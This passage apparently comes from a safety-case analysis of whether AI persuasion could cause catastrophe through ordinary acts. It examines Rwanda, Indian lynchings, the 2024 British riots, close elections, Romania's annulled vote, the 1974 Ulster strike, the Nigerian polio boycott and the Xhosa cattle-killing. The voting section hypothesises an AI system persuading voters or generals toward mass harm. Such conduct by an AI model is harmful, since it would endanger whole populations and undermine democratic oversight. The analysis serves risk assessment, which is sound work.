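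The reconciliation programme changed listeners' views of what people in their community should do or usually did, such as whether they should let their children marry into another ethnic group, but it did little to change personal beliefs, such as whether these marriages cause trouble. It also changed some behaviour. When the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share, people who had followed the health programme tended to leave them with a local official. Those who had followed the reconciliation programme were more likely to argue about this and propose sharing the responsibility.

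The experiment covered only a few communities. People listened together, so the discussions afterwards may have mattered as much as the programme. The experiment also tested a message of peace, and we can't assume that a message of hate works in the same way. Researchers couldn't ethically test a message of hate.

Still, the result plausibly explains how RTLM could have influenced people without making them hate Tutsi. Its broadcasts said that the government wanted the killing, that nobody would be punished for it and that Hutu who refused were traitors. These claims were believable because they were largely true. In the threshold model, they lowered people's thresholds by making it seem safer to join in and more dangerous to refuse. An anonymous persuader could repeat RTLM's insults but could not credibly promise that the police would let the killing happen.

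### Lynchings in India

In 2017 and 2018, mobs in India attacked strangers after WhatsApp messages warned that gangs were kidnapping children. One widely shared video came from a Pakistani child-safety campaign, but without the ending that explained this. On 1 July 2018, villagers in Rainpada, Maharashtra, beat five men to death after someone saw one of them talking to a child.

The Indian data journalism site IndiaSpend counted 69 attacks linked to such rumours between January 2017 and early July 2018, in which 33 people died. The mobs used fists, sticks and stones, and there was no sign of a central organiser. Persuasion probably made a difference, at least in the attacks that followed a specific false message, because the victims were often strangers whom nobody had any other reason to attack.

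The killings did not combine into a catastrophe. Each mob stopped after attacking the few people it suspected, so the harm grew only in proportion to the number of mobs. At the same rate of deaths per attack, killing 1,000 people would take about 2,100 separate attacks. The police would have plenty of time to respond, and people in one district would hear of innocent deaths in another.

Indian police arrested suspects, and some authorities cut off mobile internet or sent people to villages to deny the rumours. In the state of Tripura, a mob killed a man the government had hired to deny rumours. In July 2018, WhatsApp limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. The killings became less frequent later that year, but it is unclear how much the limit contributed, and similar rumours led to more attacks in 2019.

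### Germany and Britain

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz looked for a more gradual effect in Germany, where there were more than 3,000 attacks on refugees between 2015 and early 2017. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), they measured anti-refugee feeling by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks increased more in towns with higher Facebook use.

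News about refugees could cause both the posts and the attacks, so Müller and Schwarz also studied Facebook outages and local internet outages. During these outages, the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared. This is good evidence that social media spread some of the violence, though the researchers had to estimate Facebook use indirectly, partly from how many people in each town followed Nutella's Facebook page.

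An early version of the study estimated that there would have been about 13% fewer attacks without the anti-refugee posts. Most of the attacks were assaults or damage to property, including arson at refugee housing. Few were deadly, and the German police treated them as crimes. RTLM's estimated share of participation was similar, at 10%, but far more people died in Rwanda. A persuader who increases violence by a tenth causes a catastrophe only if there is already a great deal of violence.

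The British riots of 2024 spread much faster. On 29 July, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Social media users falsely claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The next evening, a crowd attacked a mosque in the town and injured more than 50 police officers. Over the following week, rioters in more than 20 towns and cities looted shops, attacked mosques and threw bricks at the police. In Rotherham, they tried to set fire to a hotel with asylum seekers inside.

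Correcting the false claim was not enough to stop the riots. On 1 August, a judge allowed the media to name the attacker, who was born in Cardiff, but the worst violence came that weekend. Many rioters were angry about immigration generally, and by then they could see others rioting and apparently getting away with it. The false claim may have helped start the riots without being needed to keep them going. It is also unclear whether the murders alone would have led to riots.

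The police and courts gave people more reason to expect punishment for rioting. Police forces sent thousands of specially trained officers to the affected areas, made more than 1,000 arrests within weeks and released pictures of suspects. Courts began sending rioters to prison on 7 August, nine days after the murders. That evening, the police prepared for more than 100 possible far-right gatherings, but few rioters came and large crowds turned out to oppose them.

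Nobody died in the riots, but about 300 police officers were injured. Policing the disorder cost around £28 million. Damage to shops and homes added to that, but the total was probably still far below the lowest financial threshold. The police inspectorate later found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned the disorder. The riots show that online messages and ordinary acts can spread violence across a country within days, but that a capable state can stop it before it becomes catastrophic.

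### Permission from the state

A state directed the violence in these cases, but a massacre in north-east India shows that a state's absence can sometimes be enough for mass killing. For several years, a popular movement in Assam had campaigned against immigrants from Bangladesh. On the morning of 18 February 1983, thousands of villagers surrounded Bengali-speaking Muslim settlements around Nellie. They killed at least 1,819 people, by the official count, in about six hours, mostly with machetes and spears, though some attackers had guns.

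The government had not ordered the attack, but a police officer had warned of one three days earlier, and too few police were nearby to prevent it. The killing stopped when security forces arrived, and no court ever convicted any of the attackers. The death toll at Nellie was above the threshold of 1,000 in Buhl and colleagues' example, though well below their "tens of thousands". It is unclear how much persuasion contributed, since disputes over land and a contested election had also divided the villages. The attackers also needed local leaders to bring them together, but such leaders do not need an official position or specialist training.

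Whether the state's permission counts as a special means depends on what its officials do. If the police are too weak, distant or indifferent to protect people, their failure is only a background condition. The absence of police made the massacre at Nellie possible, but villagers did the killing.

In Rwanda, officials sent soldiers, armed the militias, dismissed or killed people who resisted, and used their authority to recruit others. Those actions required special means. Civilians with machetes killed a great many people, but we don't know how many they could have killed if the army had stayed in its barracks. Far fewer people would probably have died if the army had protected the churches.

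To cause killing on Rwanda's scale, a persuader would therefore probably have to win over the people who control an army or a police force, or find a country where those people already wanted the killing. The second possibility is a serious problem for a safety case, because a developer who releases a system worldwide can't assume that every user's government would stop them. A system that could do little damage in Britain might do a great deal in a country where the government is arming militias.

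## Voting

An election can decide who commands the army and the police, so persuaded voters might bring to power a government under which mass killing becomes possible. Voting is harder to classify than a bank run or a riot because casting a ballot is an ordinary act but injures nobody. Any catastrophe that follows comes from how the winner uses soldiers, police, public money and the power to make laws, which hardly anyone else controls.

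### Whose means are they?

Suppose an AI system persuades enough people to elect a president who then orders the army to kill an ethnic minority. The voters needed only their ballots, but the killing required an army. The example therefore does not show that ordinary acts are enough to cause a catastrophe, and it does not refute the means claim.

The coverage claim is harder to defend, because the voters lawfully gave command of an army to someone who did not have it the day before. The AI system neither supplied a weapon nor won over a general, so testing whether it could design a weapon or break into a network would give no warning.

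An AI system could also persuade a general who already has an army, but that danger is easier to guard against because a government can watch a few hundred senior officers for signs that someone is manipulating them. It can't watch 40 million voters this way, and most people would not want it to try.

### How few votes can decide an election

Some elections are decided by very small margins. Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the margin by two votes, so the result reverses if the number of voters who switch is just over half the margin.

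| Vote | Votes cast | Margin | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2000 (Florida) | 6 million | 537 | 269 |
| US president, 2016 (Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) | 137 million nationally | 77,744 across the three states | about 38,900 |
| UK referendum on leaving the European Union, 2016 | 33.6 million | 1.27 million | about 635,000 |
| South Korean president, 2022 | 34 million | 247,077 | about 123,500 |
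| Romanian president, 2024 (second place in the first round) | 9.4 million | 2,740 | 1,371 |

Nobody knows the margin of an election until after the count. A persuader who wanted to decide the American election of 2000 would have had to guess that Florida would determine the result, and then find 269 people there who were willing to change their minds, which most voters are not. Opponents are also trying to persuade the same people, and a secret ballot weakens the feedback that spreads a riot, because nobody can see how a neighbour voted.

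A very close result also makes every influence look decisive. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 50% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A campaign that adds 0.2 points raises the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. If the candidate wins by 0.1 points, the campaign decided the election, but so did anything else that moved enough votes, such as rain in one city. Clymer and colleagues' definition requires that the outcome would otherwise have been unlikely. The candidate had an even chance without the campaign, so under this definition the campaign did not cause the victory.

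### What campaign contact does

Political campaigns have strong reasons to find out what persuades voters, yet their efforts usually achieve very little. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies. The campaigns used letters, phone calls, adverts and door-to-door canvassing.

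In the existing experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or one extra vote for every 800 people contacted. The true effect could easily be zero. The highest estimate consistent with the evidence was one extra vote for every 175 people contacted.

Even a campaign that switched only one vote for every 800 people it contacted could have changed the result in Florida in 2000, where contacting about 215,000 people would have switched the 269 votes it needed. If the margin had been one percentage point, or 60,000 votes, the campaign would have needed to switch about 30,000 votes. That would have meant contacting 24 million people, four times the number who voted.

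Kalla and Broockman's new experiments tested whether face-to-face conversation works better. A national canvassing organisation first recruited voters for surveys that seemed unrelated to its visits. Its canvassers then talked to some of them about the candidates and to others about something else, and later surveys compared the two groups. In Ohio, conversations in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six percentage points. The effect had vanished by election day, and the same canvassing closer to the election did not raise support even briefly.

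The canvassers could persuade voters in some elections. In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. In a general election they can, and by the last weeks they have probably heard most of what they care to know. Americans also vote without party labels when they vote directly on proposed laws, and in those votes campaign contact changed the result among the people it reached by an average of 3.2 points. That is more than the share of British voters who would have had to switch in 2016, but many of the American proposals were about subjects such as lotteries and teachers' pay, which voters had probably thought about much less.

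These experiments measure the effect of a campaign contacting one more person, usually once. They don't measure the effect of a candidate's policies or of months of news coverage. There were also few good studies of television and online advertising, and Kalla and Broockman accept that someone may find more persuasive messages. AI chatbots have changed voters' stated preferences in experiments, but those changes can affect an election result only if they last until people vote.

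### Fox News and German radio

A television channel can reach the same people every day for years. Fox News, a conservative channel, started in October 1996 and was available on cable in about 20% of American towns by November 2000. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years because they had different cable companies. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan used data from 9,256 towns to compare how the Republican share of the vote changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in towns with and without the channel.

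Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that had Fox News. These towns had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than other towns before the channel existed, which makes it less likely that Fox News went where conservatism was already growing.

The effect on people who watched was much larger, because most people in these towns did not watch. On one estimate, having the channel on cable raised the share of residents who watched it in a given week by 12.7 percentage points, and the Republican vote share by 0.42 points. Dividing the second figure by the first, with a small correction for turnout and for viewers who already voted Republican, gives

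1.024 × 0.42 / 12.7 = 3.4%.

Fox News persuaded about 3.4% of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican to do so. The estimate rises to 28% if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch count as viewers and the comparison is between towns in the same county. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many people watched, or for how long.

DellaVigna and Kaplan put the national effect at about 200,000 votes and think it probably decided the 2000 election. If Florida was typical, a shift of 0.15 points there would have been about 9,000 votes, far more than George W. Bush's margin of 537. But the estimate is sensitive to data handling. The researchers found no effect in an earlier draft, before they removed towns with unreliable records and gave more weight to places with more voters.

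In Germany, radio's effect on the Nazi vote depended on who controlled the broadcasts. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared the growth of the Nazi vote in areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled the news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with better access. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to broadcast Nazi propaganda, and radio helped the Nazis in the election five weeks later.

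The Nazi Party's national vote rose from 33.1% in November 1932 to 43.9% in March 1933. Radio can explain only part of the rise, because the new government was also arresting its opponents and breaking up their meetings. Hitler gained control of the radio by becoming chancellor, so the broadcasts that helped him could not have put him in office.

Differences in exposure and competition can help explain why the three studies' results differ. A canvasser gets a few minutes with a voter who has already heard from both sides, whereas Fox News had up to four years with its viewers and German radio had little competition on the air. Fox News also had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition matters. Kalla and Broockman relied mainly on random assignment, so their near-zero average is more trustworthy than the other results, which could reflect hidden differences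 between places. A persuader with a few weeks and some advertising money should probably expect results like the canvassers', but one with a trusted channel, several years and few rivals might do much better.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He was an ultranationalist who ran as an independent. Most polls had put him below 10%, and he had done much of his campaigning on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

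The court acted after the government declassified documents from the country's national defence council. According to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, these described covert online campaigns, foreign interference and illegal campaign financing that had favoured Georgescu.

Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British research group, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference or credible links between Georgescu and Russia. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up promoting him, though the party denied meaning to help him.

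Even proof of a covert campaign would not show that it changed the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. If the people the campaign persuaded would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to win him more than that, about one in six of his votes, to get him into the run-off. The number of views or fake accounts can't show that it did, because many people who watched his videos may have liked him already or voted for someone else.

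Like the evidence, the annulment was controversial. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in a report that courts may cancel elections only if several conditions and safeguards are met, according to the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025). The commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case. Romania Insider thought the Romanian court had breached most of the commission's principles. The Romanian civil rights group APADOR-CH, in *Venice Commission*, also read the report as criticism of the annulment, but noted that its findings are not binding. The European Court of Human Rights turned down Georgescu's challenge without deciding whether the evidence justified the annulment.

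Romania reran the election in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat another nationalist in the run-off with about 54% of the vote. The court had stopped a candidate before he gained the powers of office, but it had cancelled more than nine million votes on evidence the public could not fully check. A court that obeys the government could use the same power to cancel an election the government had lost.

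### From a bad result to a catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe, a dangerous candidate who wins an election must still take office, give the order and find enough soldiers or officials willing to carry it out. Courts, the legislature and regional governments may resist, and ordinary people may go on strike. If the harm takes years, voters may also get a chance to remove the government.

South Korea shows how quickly these obstacles can work. Yoon Suk Yeol won the presidency in 2022 by 0.7 percentage points. On the night of 3 December 2024, he declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some soldiers were slow to follow their orders, and enough members got into the building to vote the decree down within about three hours. Parliament impeached him later that month, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and the candidate he had beaten in 2022 won the election that followed.

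In Germany, the obstacles to dictatorship failed one after another. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and their vote fell between July and November 1932, but President Paul von Hindenburg still made Hitler chancellor. In March 1933, with the Communist members under arrest or in hiding and Nazi paramilitaries in the chamber, parliament let Hitler's government make laws without its approval. Millions of votes helped make this possible, but so did decisions by a president, party leaders, judges and generals, all of whom had power that voters lacked.

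A referendum can involve fewer steps, because people vote on the policy itself, although Parliament still had to pass laws after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that leaving will lower productivity by 4% in the long run. In an economy of about £3 trillion, that would cost roughly £120 billion a year, enough to exceed every published financial threshold within a few years. Supporters of leaving dispute the estimate and value things other than output. If a financial threshold were applied mechanically, many legitimate political choices would count as catastrophes.

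The further steps needed after an election make a catastrophe much less likely, but they may not reduce the risk enough for a safety case. Suppose persuasion raises a dangerous candidate's chance of winning by four percentage points, as in the forecast above, and a victory brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. The added risk is 0.04%, below the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. Spread over a four-year term, that is 0.01% a year, which is 1,000 times the limit of one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues sketch. The 1% is a guess, and the chance would be far higher in a country where the winner could ignore the courts.

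How much a country can undo depends on what the winner of an election does and how fast. A new government can repeal a tax, release prisoners or rejoin a treaty, but it can't reverse a massacre. If a president can order a nuclear strike in minutes, a court that takes weeks to reach a decision will be too slow to prevent it.

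## Refusing work, vaccination and planting

People can seriously harm a country without attacking it if enough of them stop doing things that others rely on. Power station staff can stay at home, parents can refuse vaccines for their children, and farmers can leave their fields unplanted. Refusing takes no skill, even when the work itself, such as running a turbine, takes years of training.

Staying at home is an ordinary act, but its effects depend on who does it. Queues get longer if one shop assistant in ten stays away, but if everyone who can run a power station does, the power fails and nobody can restore it. A post at a power station is therefore a special means, even when the person who holds it does nothing. A strike can refute the means claim only if the damage comes from the number of people who stay away, not from the absence of a few who are hard to replace.

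### The Ulster Workers' Council strike

In early 1974, Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists shared power in Northern Ireland's new government, the executive. Many Protestants opposed it, and especially the Sunningdale Agreement, which would have given the Republic of Ireland a say in running the region. A small group of Protestant trade unionists, the Ulster Workers' Council, called a general strike against the agreement. The strike lasted from 15 to 28 May and brought down the executive (Melaugh, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*).

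Anderson (1994), in *Fourteen May Days*, calls the stoppage "a lock-out, not a strike". Anderson reports that an overwhelming majority of the workforce turned up for work on the first morning, including most of the men at the shipyard where one of the strike's leaders was a shop steward. The council had organised properly only in the power stations, where workers cut the supply to 60% by lunchtime. Factories without electricity sent their staff home. Much of the other disruption came from Protestant paramilitary groups, which blocked roads. In the port of Larne, men with clubs made sure that the shops closed. At the shipyard, a rumour spread that any cars still parked there after a certain time would be burnt.

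A unionist politician had told Northern Ireland's assembly that power workers could cut electricity output below what essential users needed. The region was using about 725 megawatts, of which homes, farms, hospitals and drainage took about 480. The strikers planned to cut output to 400 megawatts, which would not be enough for these users even if every factory closed.

By the sixth day, output had fallen to about a third of normal, according to CAIN's *Chronology of some relevant events prior to the UWC strike*. Officials had already told the executive that the army could not run the power stations on its own. Time's *The Protestants Strike for Power* reported that the power workers finally threatened a total blackout, which would have stopped the pumps at every water and sewage plant. The executive's leader, Brian Faulkner, asked the British government to talk to the strikers and resigned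 when it refused.

This evidence suggests that a few workers in critical posts matter far more than numbers, but a second strike, in May 1977, suggests that those workers' decisions can depend on how many others join. Loyalists again called on Protestants to stop work, and the police recorded about 1,000 complaints of intimidation in the first three days. This time the workers at Ballylumford, which supplied about two-thirds of the region's electricity, refused to shut it down. Lynn, in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*, reports that they intended to stay at work as long as other workers ignored the strike. The British government was also better prepared, and the army was ready to seize the power stations, according to Phoenix, in *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*.

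The power workers had personal thresholds, like everyone else. In 1974 they could see that many Protestants shared their grievance. Three months before the strike, 51% of voters had backed unionists who opposed Sunningdale, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*. But in 1977 it was clear to them that most people wanted to keep working. A persuader who hoped to use a few critical workers might therefore have to win over much of the public as well.

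The strike was not a catastrophe, although a long blackout could have become one. Even then, it would have been a poor counterexample to the means claim, because it depended on power workers and on armed men at roadblocks. It also provides little evidence about persuasion, because the voters had made up their minds before it began and the paramilitaries relied on fear.

### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied how much the number of participants mattered in 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a regime. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified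 Democracy* (2025).

Chenoweth later pointed out that no government in the data had survived after 3.5% of the population mobilised against it at a peak event. Activists now call this the 3.5% rule. In the United States, 3.5% is nearly 12 million people, far fewer than it takes to win an election.

Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns against treating the 3.5% figure as a law. It describes past movements and is not a guide to what will work in future ones. Bahrain's government defeated a movement that more than 6% of the population had joined, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Good organisation and leadership probably matter about as much as size, and often explain how a movement grew large.

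The 3.5% rule also cannot be used to estimate how many people a persuader would need. If 3.5% of a country's people are willing to march against a dangerous government, many more probably sympathise with them, including some of the soldiers. A persuader who somehow got 3.5% of a contented population to march would not have that wider sympathy.

The success rate has also fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. Chenoweth thinks one reason is that movements rely too much on street protests, when strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more. Another is that governments have become better at keeping their security forces loyal. In Belgrade in 2000, by contrast, police ignored an order to fire on a crowd,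 and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it.

Mass refusal can also end a tyranny. In 1980, shipyard workers in Gdańsk went on strike against Poland's communist government. Their movement, Solidarity, had 10 million members within months and survived a crackdown. It won enough seats in the partly free elections of 1989 to lead the government, as the Harvard Kennedy School recounts. Polish workers used much the same tactic against a dictatorship that Belfast workers had used against a government shared by both communities. A test that measured only whether an AI system could persuade people to strike would not distinguish between these two cases.

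### The polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria

Refusing a vaccine is closer to a pure case of harm through numbers, because a parent who turns a vaccinator away is no harder to replace than any other parent. The harm can also jump. Suppose a child with polio would infect six others in a town where nobody is immune. If a share v of the town is immune, the child infects an average of only

6(1 − v).

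With 90% of people immune, this is 0.6, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. With 80% immune, it is 1.2, so each round is a fifth larger than the last. The threshold is about 83%. Persuading one family in ten not to vaccinate can therefore start an epidemic in a town where it brings immunity below that level, but have almost no effect in a town where immunity stays above it.

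Northern Nigeria was already well below that level of protection. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 4% of children there received a full course of routine immunisations in 2003. Polio vaccination therefore depended on mass campaigns in which vaccinators went from door to door. In July 2003, Datti Ahmed, a doctor in Kano who led an influential Islamic council, claimed that the polio vaccine contained substances that caused infertility. Five northern states suspended vaccination. Four resumed within months, but Kano did not resume until the following summer.

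Polio spread from Nigeria to 20 countries across Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and controlling the outbreak cost more than $500 million (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009, *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria*). The disease returned to 14 African countries that had already eliminated it, according to National Geographic (2016). In 2005, Indonesia had its first case in more than a decade, and the outbreak reached 288 cases by mid-November, according to PRB, a population research group. In Nigeria, recorded cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006.

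The cost was about half of OpenAI's lower financial threshold. The injuries may have been more serious, since OpenAI's higher threshold includes thousands of "grave injuries". Nigeria recorded roughly 3,100 cases from 2003 to 2006, about 2,300 more than if the number had stayed at its 2002 level, and most were children whom the disease had paralysed. But the boycott did not cause all of the increase. Cases had already risen from 56 in 2001 to 202 in 2002. According to a World Health Organization spokesman quoted by Scientific American, campaigns were missing 40% to 50% of children in some areas even years after the boycott, and parents had no chance to refuse if a team never reached their village.

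It is also hard to say how much of the boycott consisted of ordinary acts. State leaders banned the vaccination campaigns, which hardly anyone has the power to do. But they were responding to public pressure, and many parents kept refusing the vaccine after the ban ended. A father of four in Kano told Inter Press Service (*Polio*, 2009) that he did not believe the vaccine was safe, because he thought the American and Nigerian governments had forced Kano to accept it.

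Persuasion clearly played a part, but the rumour would probably have failed in a place with more trust. In 1996, the American drug company Pfizer had tested a drug on children in Kano during a meningitis outbreak, allegedly without proper consent, and several had died. A court case about the test began in April 2003. Many northerners also resented the president, a Christian from the south who had just beaten a Muslim from the north. The American ambassador at the time, John Campbell, thought the dispute was really about the north's anger with the president's government. Nobody has measured what share of the refusals the rumour caused.

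Ending the boycott took months of diplomacy by people whom northern leaders trusted more than vaccination officials, including a United Nations envoy whose father was a northern emir. The officials had expected the rumour to fade once they showed that the vaccine was safe, but scientific tests did little to change minds. Islamic scholars issued rulings in favour of vaccination, and Kano agreed to use vaccine made in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. Nigeria had already been using Indonesian vaccine for years, but the agreement let Kano's governor change his mind without embarrassment. He later had his daughter vaccinated in public.

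### COVID-19 vaccine refusal in the United States

Far more people died after declining COVID-19 vaccines. Katherine Jia and colleagues (2023) estimated that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022. They compared death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in a period when any adult could get a free dose. A team at Brown University and Microsoft had earlier estimated about 319,000 preventable deaths, but its count began in January 2021, when many people who wanted a vaccine could not yet get one.

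Even 232,000 deaths is above every published threshold. Not all of these people had refused a vaccine, since some had trouble getting time off work or had medical reasons to wait. But declining was easy, and most of the dead were adults who could have been vaccinated. Deaths rose roughly in proportion to the number of people who declined, so no tipping point was needed. Whether persuasion caused this catastrophe depends on how many of the people who declined would have accepted a vaccine if they hadn't been persuaded against it.

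In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to estimate how much this content affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They reasoned that the harm a post does depends on how many people see and notice it and on how much it changes each person's mind. In experiments with more than 18,000 people, they measured how 130 headlines about the vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of about 13,000 links popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then multiplied each prediction by the number of times American users had seen the link.

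Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more harmful per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total. A single accurate newspaper story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination received nearly 55 million views. Its headline suggested that the vaccine had killed him, which nobody had shown. Allen and colleagues estimate that flagged falsehoods lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged content that raised doubts about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

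Allen and colleagues estimated that the unflagged content reduced the number of Americans who got vaccinated by roughly 3 million, after allowing for the gap between intentions and behaviour. In late 2021, about a quarter of American adults, or 65 million people, were still unvaccinated. By these estimates, about 5% of them were unvaccinated because of misleading Facebook content. If that 5% died at the same rate as other unvaccinated adults, they account for around 11,000 of the 232,000 deaths.

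This rough calculation could be too high or too low. The experiments measured people's intentions just after they had read a headline, and many may have forgotten it by the time they could book an appointment. Facebook users who were easily put off may also have been younger, and so less likely to die. But the calculation leaves out everything people saw after March 2021, as well as television, podcasts, politicians and relatives. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that after vaccines became available to all adults, excess death rates in Florida and Ohio were 43% higher among registered Republicans than Democrats. The gap had been small before then. What Republicans heard from people they trusted may explain part of it, but so may differences between the two groups in their earlier views and in how much they avoided infection.

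The share of refusal that researchers can confidently attribute to persuasion is therefore small, though the true share may be much larger. Even the small share could mean thousands of deaths. Most of that harm seems to have come from newspapers and their readers passing on true but misleading stories, without any plan to discourage vaccination. Spreading such stories would be easier for a persuader than inventing a lie that survives fact-checking, and harder for a developer to notice.

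### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 and 1857, a prophecy persuaded most of the Xhosa people of southern Africa to destroy their food supply. The standard history is Jeff Peires's *The Dead Will Arise* (1989).

The Xhosa lived by growing grain and keeping cattle. In 1853 they had lost the latest of several wars against the British. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a ship from Europe, had then killed more than 100,000 of their animals. Meanwhile, the new governor of the Cape Colony, Sir George Grey, was trying to replace the chiefs' authority with that of British magistrates.

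Around April 1856, a girl of about 15 called Nongqawuse went to scare birds from her family's crops near the Gxarha River. She said she had met two strangers there, who gave the names of men long dead and told her that the dead would rise and that new, healthy cattle and plentiful grain would come out of the earth. The strangers also said that the living cattle were tainted by witchcraft, and that the people had to kill them all, destroy their stores of grain, stop sowing, and prepare new houses and grain pits for the world to come.

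Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the message. Sarhili, the most senior Xhosa chief, visited the river, was convinced and ordered his people to obey. Believers first expected the prophecy to come true at the full moon of August 1856. When nothing happened, they blamed those who had sold their cattle or kept some alive and put more pressure on anyone who still refused, and the slaughter spread. Peires estimates that about 85% of the Xhosa took part in the end. The last great disappointment came in February 1857, when believers waited for a sunrise unlike any other and the sun rose as usual.

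By then the Xhosa had killed about 400,000 cattle, and most people had missed the sowing season. Peires estimates that 40,000 people starved to death. The population of British Kaffraria, the part of Xhosa land under British rule, fell from 105,000 to fewer than 27,000 within about two years, as people died or left to look for food. Tens of thousands went to work for white farmers in the colony. Grey shut down a charity that was feeding the starving, sent survivors away to work and gave much of the emptied land to settlers.

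Historians disagree about why so many people believed the prophecy. Grey and his officials claimed that the chiefs had invented it to drive a starving people into war. Peires found no good evidence for this, and people without food would struggle to fight. In many Xhosa accounts, Grey planned the disaster and tricked Nongqawuse. Peires rejects this too, but argues that Grey ruthlessly exploited the famine once it began.

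Peires's own explanation starts with lungsickness. People whose cattle were already dying had less to lose by killing them, and the idea that the herds were tainted fit what they saw. Chiefs whose herds had escaped the disease were more likely to doubt the prophecy. Peires also argues that Mhlakaza had once worked for an Anglican clergyman and mixed Christian ideas about resurrection with Xhosa beliefs about the ancestors. Sheila Boniface Davies (2007) disputes this because there is little evidence that Mhlakaza was the clergyman's servant. Timothy Stapleton (1991) sees the movement partly as a revolt by ordinary Xhosa against chiefs who had failed them and whose power rested on cattle. These disputes are hard to settle because much of the evidence comes from colonial officials and missionaries.

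Each of these explanations still requires persuasion. Even if lungsickness had killed many more cattle, it could not have stopped anyone from sowing grain. Without the prophecy, or something very like it, the Xhosa would have planted in 1856 as they did every year. Other prophets had made similar promises, so a similar movement might have arisen without Nongqawuse, but it would still have spread through persuasion.

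The acts were also ordinary ones, as men slaughtered cattle they already owned and women, who did most of the planting, left the fields unplanted. Sarhili's support was important, and some people acted under pressure from believers, who threatened their neighbours and stole from them. But his men could not have killed 400,000 cattle themselves, and some people refused his order, so it had limits. The death toll is above every published threshold except, perhaps, the financial ones, which are hard to apply to a society that counted its wealth in cattle. Persuasion was not the only cause of the famine, since Grey's decisions made it worse. Even so, it is hard to find a clearer case of catastrophe through persuasion and ordinary acts.

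The Xhosa refusal to plant would be difficult to repeat in a rich country today. In 1856, almost every Xhosa household grew its own food, so almost everyone could stop. Where farmers are one or two per cent of the population, a refusal to sow would depend on that small group, who have land and equipment that most people lack. The country could import grain while it looked for others to do the work. Planting is still an ordinary act in places where most families live on what they grow.

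### How quickly a refusal does harm

A refusal becomes dangerous when people run out of what they have stored. Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, so the Belfast power workers could close factories within hours. Grain and cattle lasted the Xhosa for months. Immunity lasts for years in the children who have it, but several million babies are born in Nigeria every year without it. Polio cases there were still rising two years after Kano ended its boycott.

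Slow harm gives other people time to respond. About ten months passed between Nongqawuse's vision and the final disappointment. Charles Brownlee, a colonial official, spent much of that time urging a senior chief called Sandile to keep his people planting. Sandile hesitated for months and then joined the slaughter. The warning was correct, but it came from a government that had just defeated his people in a war. Time was more useful in Nigeria, where the negotiators found people Kano's leaders were willing to believe.

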